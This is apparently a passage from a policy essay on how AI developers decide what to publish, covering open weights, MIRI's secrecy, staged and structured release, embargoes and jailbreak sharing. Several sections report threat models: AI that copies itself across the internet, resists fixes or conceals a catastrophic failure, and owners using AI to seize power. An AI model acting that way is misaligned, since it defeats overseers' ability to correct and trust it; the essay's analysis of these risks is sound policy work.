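Many companies also defend open weights. In July 2026, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compares open models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leaders in closed models, had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. By 2 August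 the letter had 235 signers, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells the chips that run open models.

Almost everyone who favours openness makes some exception. Gladstein and the letter's signers defend open weights, which is much less than complete openness. Bostrom wrote in 2016 that he had not heard anybody call for publishing the code of autonomous weapons.

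### The case for secrecy by default

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, explained why in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018).

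One reason was that nobody could predict what a theoretical result would lead to. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that users know how large an error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety result like that would be harmless to publish. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop neural networks that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI could not tell which kind its own results would resemble, so it wanted to wait before publishing, perhaps for a very long time.

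Another reason was that staff who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, which might have excluded many of the best ones. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, a researcher could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if MIRI wanted to release it. This is a good argument for privacy during research, though the evidence came from the impressions of people who favoured the policy.

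Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's ideas were still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that explaining them would take time away from improving them.

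He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and it would lose collaborators working on the same problems. The longer it waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, but outsiders could not easily check this because they could not see most of the research.

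Soares conceded that the danger from publishing would be smaller if advanced AI arrived soon, since new theory would have little time to influence how companies built it. AI has advanced so much since 2018 that this concession now weakens the case for keeping abstract theory secret, though not the case for withholding a training method that a competitor could use next month.

MIRI's secrecy was also only partial. It withheld its technical work but published strategic information, in a long account of its goals, its reasons and the drawbacks of its policy.

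### What complete openness gives away

The most serious objection to publishing everything is that nobody can undo it. A developer cannot withdraw published weights or ban the people who misuse them. Krakovna thought releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it. The AGI might also copy itself across the internet, which would make it difficult to shut down.

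Secrecy is easier to reverse than publication, so a developer that is unsure about a result has a reason to wait. Suppose a result has a 90% chance of doing one unit of good and a 10% chance of doing five units of harm. Publishing it at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a fifth but show whether the result was beneficial or harmful. If the developer then published only a beneficial result, the expected value of waiting would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Waiting would be better, even though publishing at once has a positive expected value. But if the developer learned nothing during the year, it would lose a fifth of the benefit and still face the same risk.

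This objection is much stronger for weights and working programs than for ideas that others will soon discover anyway, but complete openness treats them all the same. A developer could instead publish papers and data, which Krakovna considered more important to research than code. This could provide much of the scientific benefit without giving everyone a ready-to-run system.

Openness also spreads power less than Musk suggested, because those with the most computing power would keep their advantage. Bostrom thought one company was more likely to make a decisive breakthrough than to control most of the world's computers, so sharing breakthroughs should make a monopoly less likely. But influence would then depend largely on existing wealth, and closer competition would leave the leading developer less time for safety work.

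None of this refutes Gladstein's argument as it applies to models too weak to do serious harm. A private assistant that helps someone write and organise does not need to be the most capable model in the world.

### What secrecy hides

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 against developing AGI in secret. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the delay to grow as AI became more powerful, because leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. He also expected companies to use the secret system during the delay to build better ones.

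His safety argument runs as follows:

1. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.
2. Hurried development would produce several failures. In most, the AI would not try to stop anyone from fixing the problem, but in a few it would.
3. Once AI systems were more capable than people and had wide access to a company's computers, a single failure that the AI concealed could be catastrophic.
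4. The small group in charge would have strong motives to believe that its methods had worked, so it might well miss the failure.

Kokotajlo thought secrecy would be dangerous even if the AI was safe. Its owners could ask it to help them take over the government. Even without that ambition, they might misuse it. For example, executives who had taken reckless risks might fear prosecution if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid it.

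He once opposed openness because he expected it to make rivals race harder, but he later came to think they would race nearly as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn about the project through spying. Stalin learned about the bomb even though the Manhattan Project hid it from most of Congress.

This reply is only partly convincing. Companies do respond to news about one another, as OpenAI did when it heard rumours about the Navier–Stokes problem, so they are not always racing as hard as they can. American companies are also less likely than the Chinese government to have spies inside their competitors. Disclosing a capability may therefore do more harm than Kokotajlo suggests. But company leaders have a motive to exaggerate that harm, as he points out, and the public still has no other way to learn about a risk it would bear.

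His own proposal is a compromise. The public would know what the latest systems could do and could criticise the people in charge, but terrorists would not get the weights. Once a system passed certain benchmarks, the company would publish the best scores of its internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them. It would also publish a safety case, a detailed argument that its work was not endangering people, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the safety case, studying the models and solving alignment problems.

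These criticisms apply much less to MIRI, because it was not training powerful models. Its secrecy may have slowed safety research elsewhere, but it did not hide a dangerous system from the people it could harm.

### Publishing the objective without the optimiser

Krakovna rejected both complete openness and complete secrecy in 2016 and wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what each should share. She thought releasing no code would be impractical, since researchers wanted recognition and needed to repeat one another's experiments. Her main example was publishing the code for a system's objective but not for the optimiser that achieves it, so that the public could check whether the objective represented society's values.

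This makes sense for a program whose designers write its goal by hand. If a delivery robot earns a point for each parcel and loses ten for hitting a pedestrian, anyone can read those numbers and object to them. But companies train today's language models in several stages, and readers can learn less about the finished model from the code for each objective.

| Stage | What training rewards | What the objective's code would tell the public |
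|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next piece of text | Almost nothing about values |
| Learning from human ratings | A high grade from a reward model | Little, without the reward model and the ratings |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A correct answer or a program that passes its tests | What counts as success on those tasks |

For learning from human ratings, a common objective is to maximise the average value of

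r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is a request, y is an answer and r is the grade that a reward model gives the answer. The current model gives that answer with probability π, and the model from before this stage gives it with probability π₀. The second term penalises large changes, and β sets how heavily. A developer could publish this formula without revealing anything about its values, because those are in r. The reward model is a neural network, and nobody can read its weights as a list of principles.

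Publishing the reward model would reveal more, since outsiders could test which answers it prefers. But a competitor could also use it in training, so disclosing the objective would also mean giving away technical help that Krakovna wanted to withhold.

Training a system to pursue a goal does not guarantee that the system adopts it. MIRI gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. Similarly, a model that earned high grades in training might have learned a different goal that happened to produce high grades. Kokotajlo adds that researchers have no laws for predicting which goals training will produce and could not reliably measure those goals afterwards. Even a complete and readable objective would therefore show only what the developer rewarded.

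Published model specifications are the closest current equivalent to Krakovna's idea. They describe in ordinary language how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude since 2023. Such specifications are more useful to the public than a formula because people can read them and disagree with them. One of Kokotajlo's examples is whether an AI should side with the government or the company's leaders if the two disagree. A developer can give its answer in a specification before the question becomes urgent.

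A specification is still a statement of intent, so it is strategic information. Outsiders can't tell from the text how closely the developer followed it in training, or whether the model will follow it in unfamiliar situations, but they can compare the model's behaviour with it. If a model lies to a user, the specification shows whether the developer intended this or failed to prevent it. Krakovna's example therefore lets outsiders check what a developer wants but not verify what it has built.

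### Openness by component

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law review article that circulated as a draft in August 2025, divides AI more finely than Krakovna did. The draft lists seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request), operational controls and records, and the people involved. The published version, *Untangling AI Openness*, adds the applications built on a model.

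Nobel and colleagues treat the openness of each component as a matter of degree and consider how it affects safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. The same disclosure can help one goal and harm another, or both help and harm the same goal. For example, publishing a model's weights may allow outside researchers to find dangerous flaws, but also allow criminals to use the model to write malware.

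They say the habit of calling a whole model "open" or "closed" comes from the history of open-source software, where openness mostly meant access to source code. This can lead to poor laws. In the draft, they complain that the EU's AI Act relaxes some rules for developers who publish weights, architecture and information about use, but misses a chance to require openness about data sets.

They also argue that treating openness as all or nothing makes a ban on powerful open-weight models more likely. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications that developers of the most powerful open-weight models could not have provided, because they cannot update or monitor downloaded copies. A legislator who sees models only as open or closed might see no choice between allowing these models and prohibiting them. A legislator who considers a model's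 components separately has other options, such as requiring more information about training data or about how the model performs in use.

The framework's drawback is its complexity, since eight components and four goals require 32 separate judgements, and there are 28 pairs of components whose openness might interact. In their draft abstract, Nobel and colleagues promised policymakers "a playbook" for adjusting the law, but in the published abstract they more modestly offer "a research agenda". Their framework is good for exposing a badly designed rule, but a developer with a result to publish next week could not settle all 32 questions first.

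### The case for simple rules

Simple rules are also easier to check. A developer that promises to publish every model has broken its promise if it hides one, but a developer that promises to publish every model that is safe to publish can claim that the hidden one was dangerous. Krakovna thought it would be difficult to verify what a company shares, or to enforce complete openness or secrecy. Under a selective policy, someone must also judge whether each omission was justified.

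The developer usually knows most about the danger and also profits from the decision. Meta's releases in October 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether caution or profit is the motive. The company released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, without publishing the weights, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Nobel and colleagues note. Caution would explain keeping the stronger model closed, but so would a plan to sell the best product and give away another.

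These are strong arguments against case-by-case judgement, but they do not require the same rule for every component. A developer could promise to publish all its internal benchmark scores but no weights for models above a certain level of capability. Outsiders could check this promise almost as easily as a blanket one, though they would still have to find out whether the developer had hidden anything. The developer could also still choose a convenient threshold, so it should set the threshold before it knows which products the rule will affect.

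### Openness as a promise

A simple rule can also serve as a promise about the future. Bostrom thought that if competitors expected to share in the benefits of AI even if they lost the race, they would have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. In the race models above, the promise would reduce enmity.

In the 2013 model, if every team's capability is public and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3/e, where e is the runner-up's enmity. If that enmity is 0.8 without a promise to share, the safety level is about 0.38. If a fully credible promise would halve the enmity, safety would rise to 0.75. But if the runner-up sees only a 50% chance that the leader will keep the promise, its enmity falls only to 0.6 and safety rises only to 0.5, so doubt about the promise removes two-thirds of the gain in safety.

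Bostrom was most attracted to the idea that a developer might do well to be open early, when openness does less harm, and become closed later. But if a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness today is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. Bostrom also raised the objection that if switching from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a developer keeps more options by starting closed.

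OpenAI's early history illustrates the problem. In a January 2016 e-mail quoted by Willison (2024), Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and said it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped recruitment. This plan followed Bostrom's sequence almost exactly. The public did not see the e-mail until 2024, so people could have mistaken OpenAI's early papers and code for a promise to stay open.

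OpenAI's founding announcement had left room for the change. It encouraged researchers to publish but did not require it, and the words "as is possible safely", which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the day after the launch, allowed for exceptions. Critics later treated the announcement as a commitment, although it described an attitude.

Sutskever's distinction suggests an alternative to both extremes, since a developer can promise to share the benefits of AI without promising to publish the code. Bostrom's examples include competitors owning shares in one another, joint research ventures and pledges to develop advanced AI for the common good. Shareholdings are the most convincing, because a company that owns part of a rival gains from the rival's success whether or not it trusts the rival's intentions. However, they would do nothing for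 people who own no shares, and they could concentrate power further if the companies began to act as one.

### Which criticisms survive

The strongest criticisms of complete openness and complete secrecy concern different information. Openness is most dangerous when a developer publishes weights or working code that could cause serious harm, because the developer cannot recall them. The greatest danger of secrecy comes from hiding what a developer's most capable systems can do, how it tests them and who controls them. A developer can therefore answer much of both criticisms by withholding dangerous weights and code but publishing information about capabilities, testing and control.

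The hardest remaining conflict is over safety research. A scientist looking for hidden goals inside a model needs more than test results and a specification, but publishing the weights would help everyone else too. Kokotajlo's monitored access would allow some of this work, though supervising 10,000 researchers is much harder than supervising ten. Outsiders would also still depend on the developer's goodwill, because the developer would decide whom to admit and what they could examine.

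A compromise also does not fully answer the criticism about concentrated power. If people know what a company's AI can do, they have a better chance of objecting before the company abuses it, but they still don't have a system of their own. Open weights give them one that the company can't take away, so the argument for releasing weights remains strong for any model whose misuse society could withstand.

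## Choosing the form, the audience and the date

A developer that has decided to withhold its weights and publish its test results still has to decide how much detail to give, who should see it and when. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that the AI community should answer five questions about publishing:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
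2. In what circumstances should researchers use each option?
3. What process should they follow to decide?
4. Who should take part in the decision?
5. Who should manage and pay for all this?

They divided the first question into content (what to release), timing and distribution (who receives it). Even in 2019, when AI researchers strongly favoured openness, few chose the most open option every time. Researchers seldom published a system that anyone could run, and they publicised some papers much more than others.

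Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that people who think today's systems are harmless may still want to practise being cautious before more dangerous ones arrive. Others see little value in caution. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a publicity stunt.

### Staged release and GPT-2

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by e-mail or automate abuse on social media, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. It released a larger one in May, another in August and the largest in November. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, and staggering the releases let OpenAI watch how people used one version before releasing the next. In May it also published sample text from all four versions, which let others work on detecting the output of models they did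 not yet have.

OpenAI gave outside researchers early access during those nine months. A team at Cornell studied how easily the model's disinformation fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned.

OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical skill and seemed to lack the means to act. Solaiman and colleagues admit that forums reveal much less about governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources, so the monitoring was reassuring mainly about amateurs. It also could not show that delaying some versions had worked, because GPT-2 might have done just as little harm if OpenAI had released every version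 at once.

To share the model privately, OpenAI had to negotiate at length with prospective partners, and each additional partner made a leak more likely. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was also unsure whether other laboratories would publish similar models or how soon, and afterwards it learned little about how attempts to replicate the model were going. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Brown University students mentioned earlier published theirs in August, so OpenAI's last three months of delay probably achieved little.

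A staged release can also end early by accident. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the online version appeared.

OpenAI chose its own partners, which is convenient but can make them less independent, because they may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could decide who gets a model early.

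### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the information in its weights, which anyone could copy. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet.

Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information does not work well for technology, because users who know enough to do good with it usually know enough to do harm. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce any text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. GPT-2's staged release had a similar weakness, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news. OpenAI also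 had no control over any version once people had downloaded it.

A developer that hosts its model can control how people use it. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way in 2020, it generally allowed safe uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as writing social media posts case by case. It could monitor customers, block those who broke the rules and change the rules later. Hosting could also let outside safety researchers do some of the research that otherwise requires published weights. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program for examining the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results.

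Hosting does not fully protect the model from distillation by rivals. Shevlane proposed limiting the number of requests each user could make. But Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate that Anthropic had reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts for distillation. Limiting each account does little to stop a company that can open thousands.

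Structured access also gives the developer power over everyone who needs the model. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He adds that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. This is a good argument for public rules on access, but until they exist, the developer sets the rules itself and has a commercial interest in them.

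### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic combined structured access with staged release for Claude Mythos Preview, the model described earlier that found serious software vulnerabilities. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Google, a direct competitor in AI, was one of the partners. It could use the model to find flaws in its own software and could see how capable the model was, but it did not get the weights.

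Anthropic then widened the audience:

- **June:** It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.
- **October:** It opened three tiers of access to its advanced models for security professionals, who could apply for the level that suited their work.
- **November:** It offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that these are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in dangerous areas.

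This is more precise than holding back a larger model, because the public gets most of the abilities and only the dangerous ones require vetting. Anthropic could also withdraw access, as it did in June when the US government ordered it to suspend the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5. However, the safety of the public version depends entirely on its safeguards.

Anthropic told the maintainers of the affected software about the flaws the model had found, and published technical details of some flaws after the maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the document has not changed since April. The hash alone does not show that the flaw is real.

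Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. They could find flaws faster than anyone could verify and fix them, so the head start was less useful than one might expect from that number. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best defensive tools, but it had given access to about 200 organisations. The programme may have protected many people by making widely used software safer, but most organisations had to wait for others to fix the flaws.

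### Embargoes

An embargo delays publication for a fixed time, which helps most when someone can use that time to prevent harm. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a confidential project that began in late 2023 and tested whether AI could get past biosecurity screening systems. For ten months the company worked privately with other organisations on methods for finding weaknesses and on fixes, which users around the world have since adopted. When it published the research, it kept some data and methods under controlled access through IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit.

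Anthropic used a shorter delay for a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that would let computers check who sent a message. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared advance copies of its research with the US government and industry. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, with code to demonstrate it.

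Publishing the code did little harm, because nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real data. Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do if AI breaks a system that people already rely on. A two-month delay might not give people enough time to replace the system, and a government with an advance copy could use the attack as well as defend against it.

Embargoes are harder to justify when nobody is using the delay to prepare a defence. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some AI papers, for example, mainly preserves the company's commercial advantage.

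A developer can tie publication to a condition instead of a date, as Anthropic did when it promised to publish details of each software flaw once it was fixed. A condition suits the danger better than a date does, but the developer might never publish if the condition is vague or is never met. It would be sensible to also set a date by which the developer must either publish or explain why not.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

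Developers can also tell one another about a danger without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how this works under the March 2025 agreement mentioned earlier. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can report vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety or security purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research.

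The Forum kept the scope narrow to give people working on a particular problem information they could use. It argues that companies share less if they fear losing a competitive advantage, breaking the law or triggering a duty to report an incident to a regulator. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, and has designed its system to comply with competition law.

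In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This suggests they share not only warnings but also some ways of making models safer, which the original description of the agreement had left unclear. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how large they are or whether any company is keeping its best safety work to itself.

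The companies have a commercial reason to cooperate on some threats. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Success would protect their revenue and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, so it would be weak evidence that they would also share a safety technique that gave one of them an advantage.

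A warning shared through the Forum may also not reach some of the companies that need it, because xAI and the Chinese developers do not take part. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and is exploring how to include governments. Meanwhile, a developer can brief a government directly about a new capability.

### The disclosure ladder

Researchers can often prove that a danger exists without giving others the means to cause it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. He proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for safety research. The last column of the table relates these levels to Whittlestone and Ovadya's three choices.

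| Level | What researchers release | What they restrict |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Public | Code, data where the law allows, testing tools, overall results and a summary of uncertainties | Nothing beyond legal limits on data |
| L1: Public with redactions | The public material without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks | Content |
| L2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who repeat the work or try to break it | Distribution |
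| L3: Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself when it is safer | Timing |

Researchers can combine these options, although Navaie presents them as levels. For example, they could publish a redacted paper, show the full version to vetted experts and release the redacted parts a year later.

Controlled access would let outsiders check results that are too dangerous to publish in full, which could fill a gap in independent checking. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, a small sample, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to disprove its main claim.

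Navaie also proposes that a committee decide whether to withhold material. It would include the lead researcher, an unaffiliated safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, what precautions were possible, which level applied and when to reconsider. Its members would sign a public log entry, and others could challenge the decision before a new committee.

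This would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for secrecy, because named people would have to defend each decision. But rivals could learn from a public log what kind of discovery to look for, much as the silence of American physicists alerted Flyorov. The committee's questions mainly concern misuse, so it would need other questions to judge whether a result would intensify a race.

Cryptography can separate evidence from capability even more strictly. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2026, Google used one to support its claim that it had a much more efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common form of encryption. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) how it had exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof of a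 better result. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but the episode shows that outsiders need to examine the proof software as well as the proof.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a laboratory discovers a method that lets it train a model of the same quality with a third of the computing power. The new model is very good at finding software flaws, and the laboratory expects the model's successor to reach a dangerous level of ability a year earlier than planned. During testing, the staff also find a jailbreak that works on several companies' existing models.

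The laboratory could separate the result as follows:

| Item | Who learns of it first | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Nobody outside the laboratory | After six months, unless a review finds good reason to wait |
| Size of the gain | The government, immediately and in confidence | With the method |
| Resulting capabilities | The government and external evaluators, as soon as tests finish | At launch, or within three months if the model stays internal |
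| Safety flaw | Affected developers, immediately through the Forum or directly | A general account after fixes, or within 90 days with the working prompts removed |
| Forecast | The government, immediately and in confidence | As a range of dates, with the capabilities |

The government needs to know the size of the gain because rules based on computing power may no longer cover the models they were meant for. A model that used to require 2.4 × 10^26 operations would now be just as capable with only 0.8 × 10^26, which is below California's threshold. The laboratory shouldn't publish the figure yet, because rivals would learn from it that a much better method exists.

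Publishing the capabilities and forecast could also make rivals hurry. But people outside the laboratory would bear much of the risk, so hiding this information for long would be hard to justify. Giving the forecast as a range would be more honest than giving a single date and might cause less alarm.

The jailbreak is easier to report separately because it also works on older models, so the laboratory can describe it without mentioning the new method. If it affected only models trained with the new method, a full warning would reveal part of that method. The laboratory could instead share a test for the flaw without explaining its cause.

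The best date for publishing the method depends partly on how soon a rival would have it anyway. Suppose the rival would need R months to rediscover the method and get it working, or A months to apply a published version. If the laboratory waits E months before publishing, it saves the rival

max(0, R − A − E) months

If A is 3, the results are:

| Time to rediscover | Months saved if published now | Months saved after a six-month embargo | Embargo needed to save the rival nothing |
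|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 | 0 | 6 months |
| 18 months | 15 | 9 | 15 months |

Keeping the method secret for more than six months gives the laboratory no further advantage over this rival in the nine-month case, but publishing at six months would still help the rival considerably in the 18-month case. If the laboratory thinks the two cases equally likely, a six-month embargo would reduce the time that publication is expected to save the rival from 10.5 months to 4.5. It would make sense to review the decision at six months, using any new evidence of what rivals know, and to publish unless there was a specific reason to wait.

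This arithmetic ignores several important things:

- **Clues:** Announcing the capabilities might cut the time to rediscover the method from 18 months to 12. The rival would gain six months from the announcement alone, and publishing the method after a six-month embargo would save it only three more.
- **Uncertainty:** The laboratory has to guess how long rediscovery will take. OpenAI couldn't estimate this well for GPT-2, and a leak could end the embargo at any time.
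- **Other users:** A criminal group might never discover the method by itself, so an embargo would delay its access but not prevent it. Universities and safety researchers would also lose six months of cheaper training.
- **Computing power:** If the laboratory has ten times as much as its rival, keeping the method secret gives it the equivalent of a thirtyfold advantage. Publishing would reduce that to ten, so the rival still would not catch up.
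- **Use of the lead:** Six months could pay for the kind of safety work Bostrom imagined. If the laboratory spends them training a larger model instead, the embargo may help its business without making anyone safer.
- **Imitation:** If other laboratories respond with embargoes of their own, each will wait longer for the others' results. The first laboratory could then lose more from their delays than it gained from its own.

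## How AI laboratories decide what to publish

The laboratory in the worked example could consider each item on its merits, but in a real company the researchers who found the result, the safety team, the lawyers and the executives may want different outcomes. Outsiders seldom learn who made the final decision. Frontier developers publish principles and hundreds of pages of test results, but very little about how they decide whether to release a particular piece of research. Most of the evidence about those decisions comes from current and former staff.

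What they release is easier to see. The table gives a rough picture for the main developers in late 2026.

| Developer | Technical information it releases | Technical information it withholds | Strategic information it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some safety techniques, a few open models | Weights and training methods of its leading models | System cards, pretraining losses, figures on AI doing its research |
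| Anthropic | Much of its safety research | Weights, most research on capabilities | System cards, risk reports, a constitution, a loss curve |
| Google DeepMind | Scientific tools such as AlphaFold, smaller open models | Gemini's weights, and some papers for six months or more | Model cards and safety tests |
| Meta | Weights of Muse Spark Open | Weights of Muse Wonder | Benchmark scores, general statements about what it will open |
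| DeepSeek | Weights and detailed papers | Training data | Benchmark scores, some training costs |
| Alibaba | Weights of many Qwen models, technical reports | Training data, weights of some of its largest models | Benchmark scores |

### OpenAI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI was largely right about both changes, but not about why it would publish less. When it withheld most details of GPT-4 in 2023, its chief scientist said competition was the main reason.

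OpenAI now gives a more flattering explanation for hiding o1-preview's chain of thought. The Next Web reports a footnote in which the company says it did so mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, and only secondarily to prevent distillation. In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons but didn't rank them. The new ranking may be accurate, but a company's later account of its own motives is weak evidence.

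More is public on the strategic side. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that frontier laboratories share safety research and what they learn about new risks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, went further, arguing that the public needed to understand how the most capable systems were developing inside the laboratories, as well as particular risks, incidents and safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

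Fortune (2026) called this an unusually detailed picture of how far a leading company had automated its research. It also noted that OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A second instalment in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), compared spending on agents with labour costs and covered how researchers spent their time, how much code they changed and how many experiments they ran. The pretraining figures followed four days later. In a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of secret AGI projects, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

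Some of the people who prepared the September figures were unsure whether publishing all of them was wise. In a LessWrong post, *Research acceleration*, a member of the team asked readers which graphs had done more good than harm. Another member asked other AI companies to publish similar data. They deserve credit for asking, but they did so after publication, when OpenAI could no longer take back a harmful graph.

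The Charter describes no procedure for reviewing research, and staff accounts give only a partial picture. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former policy researcher's account that getting approval had become more burdensome over the years, and that it was "much harder" to publish work that raised a policy problem without offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff remembered the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, as mostly free to publish. These accounts describe different teams at different times, so both could be accurate.

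In April 2026, Sam Altman published a newer list of OpenAI's principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, but he did not mention publishing research. He also called the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but said it had led OpenAI to release systems gradually and learn from each. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to the promise of transparency only if they know its current rule on publishing, and the Charter's forecast is still the clearest statement of that rule.

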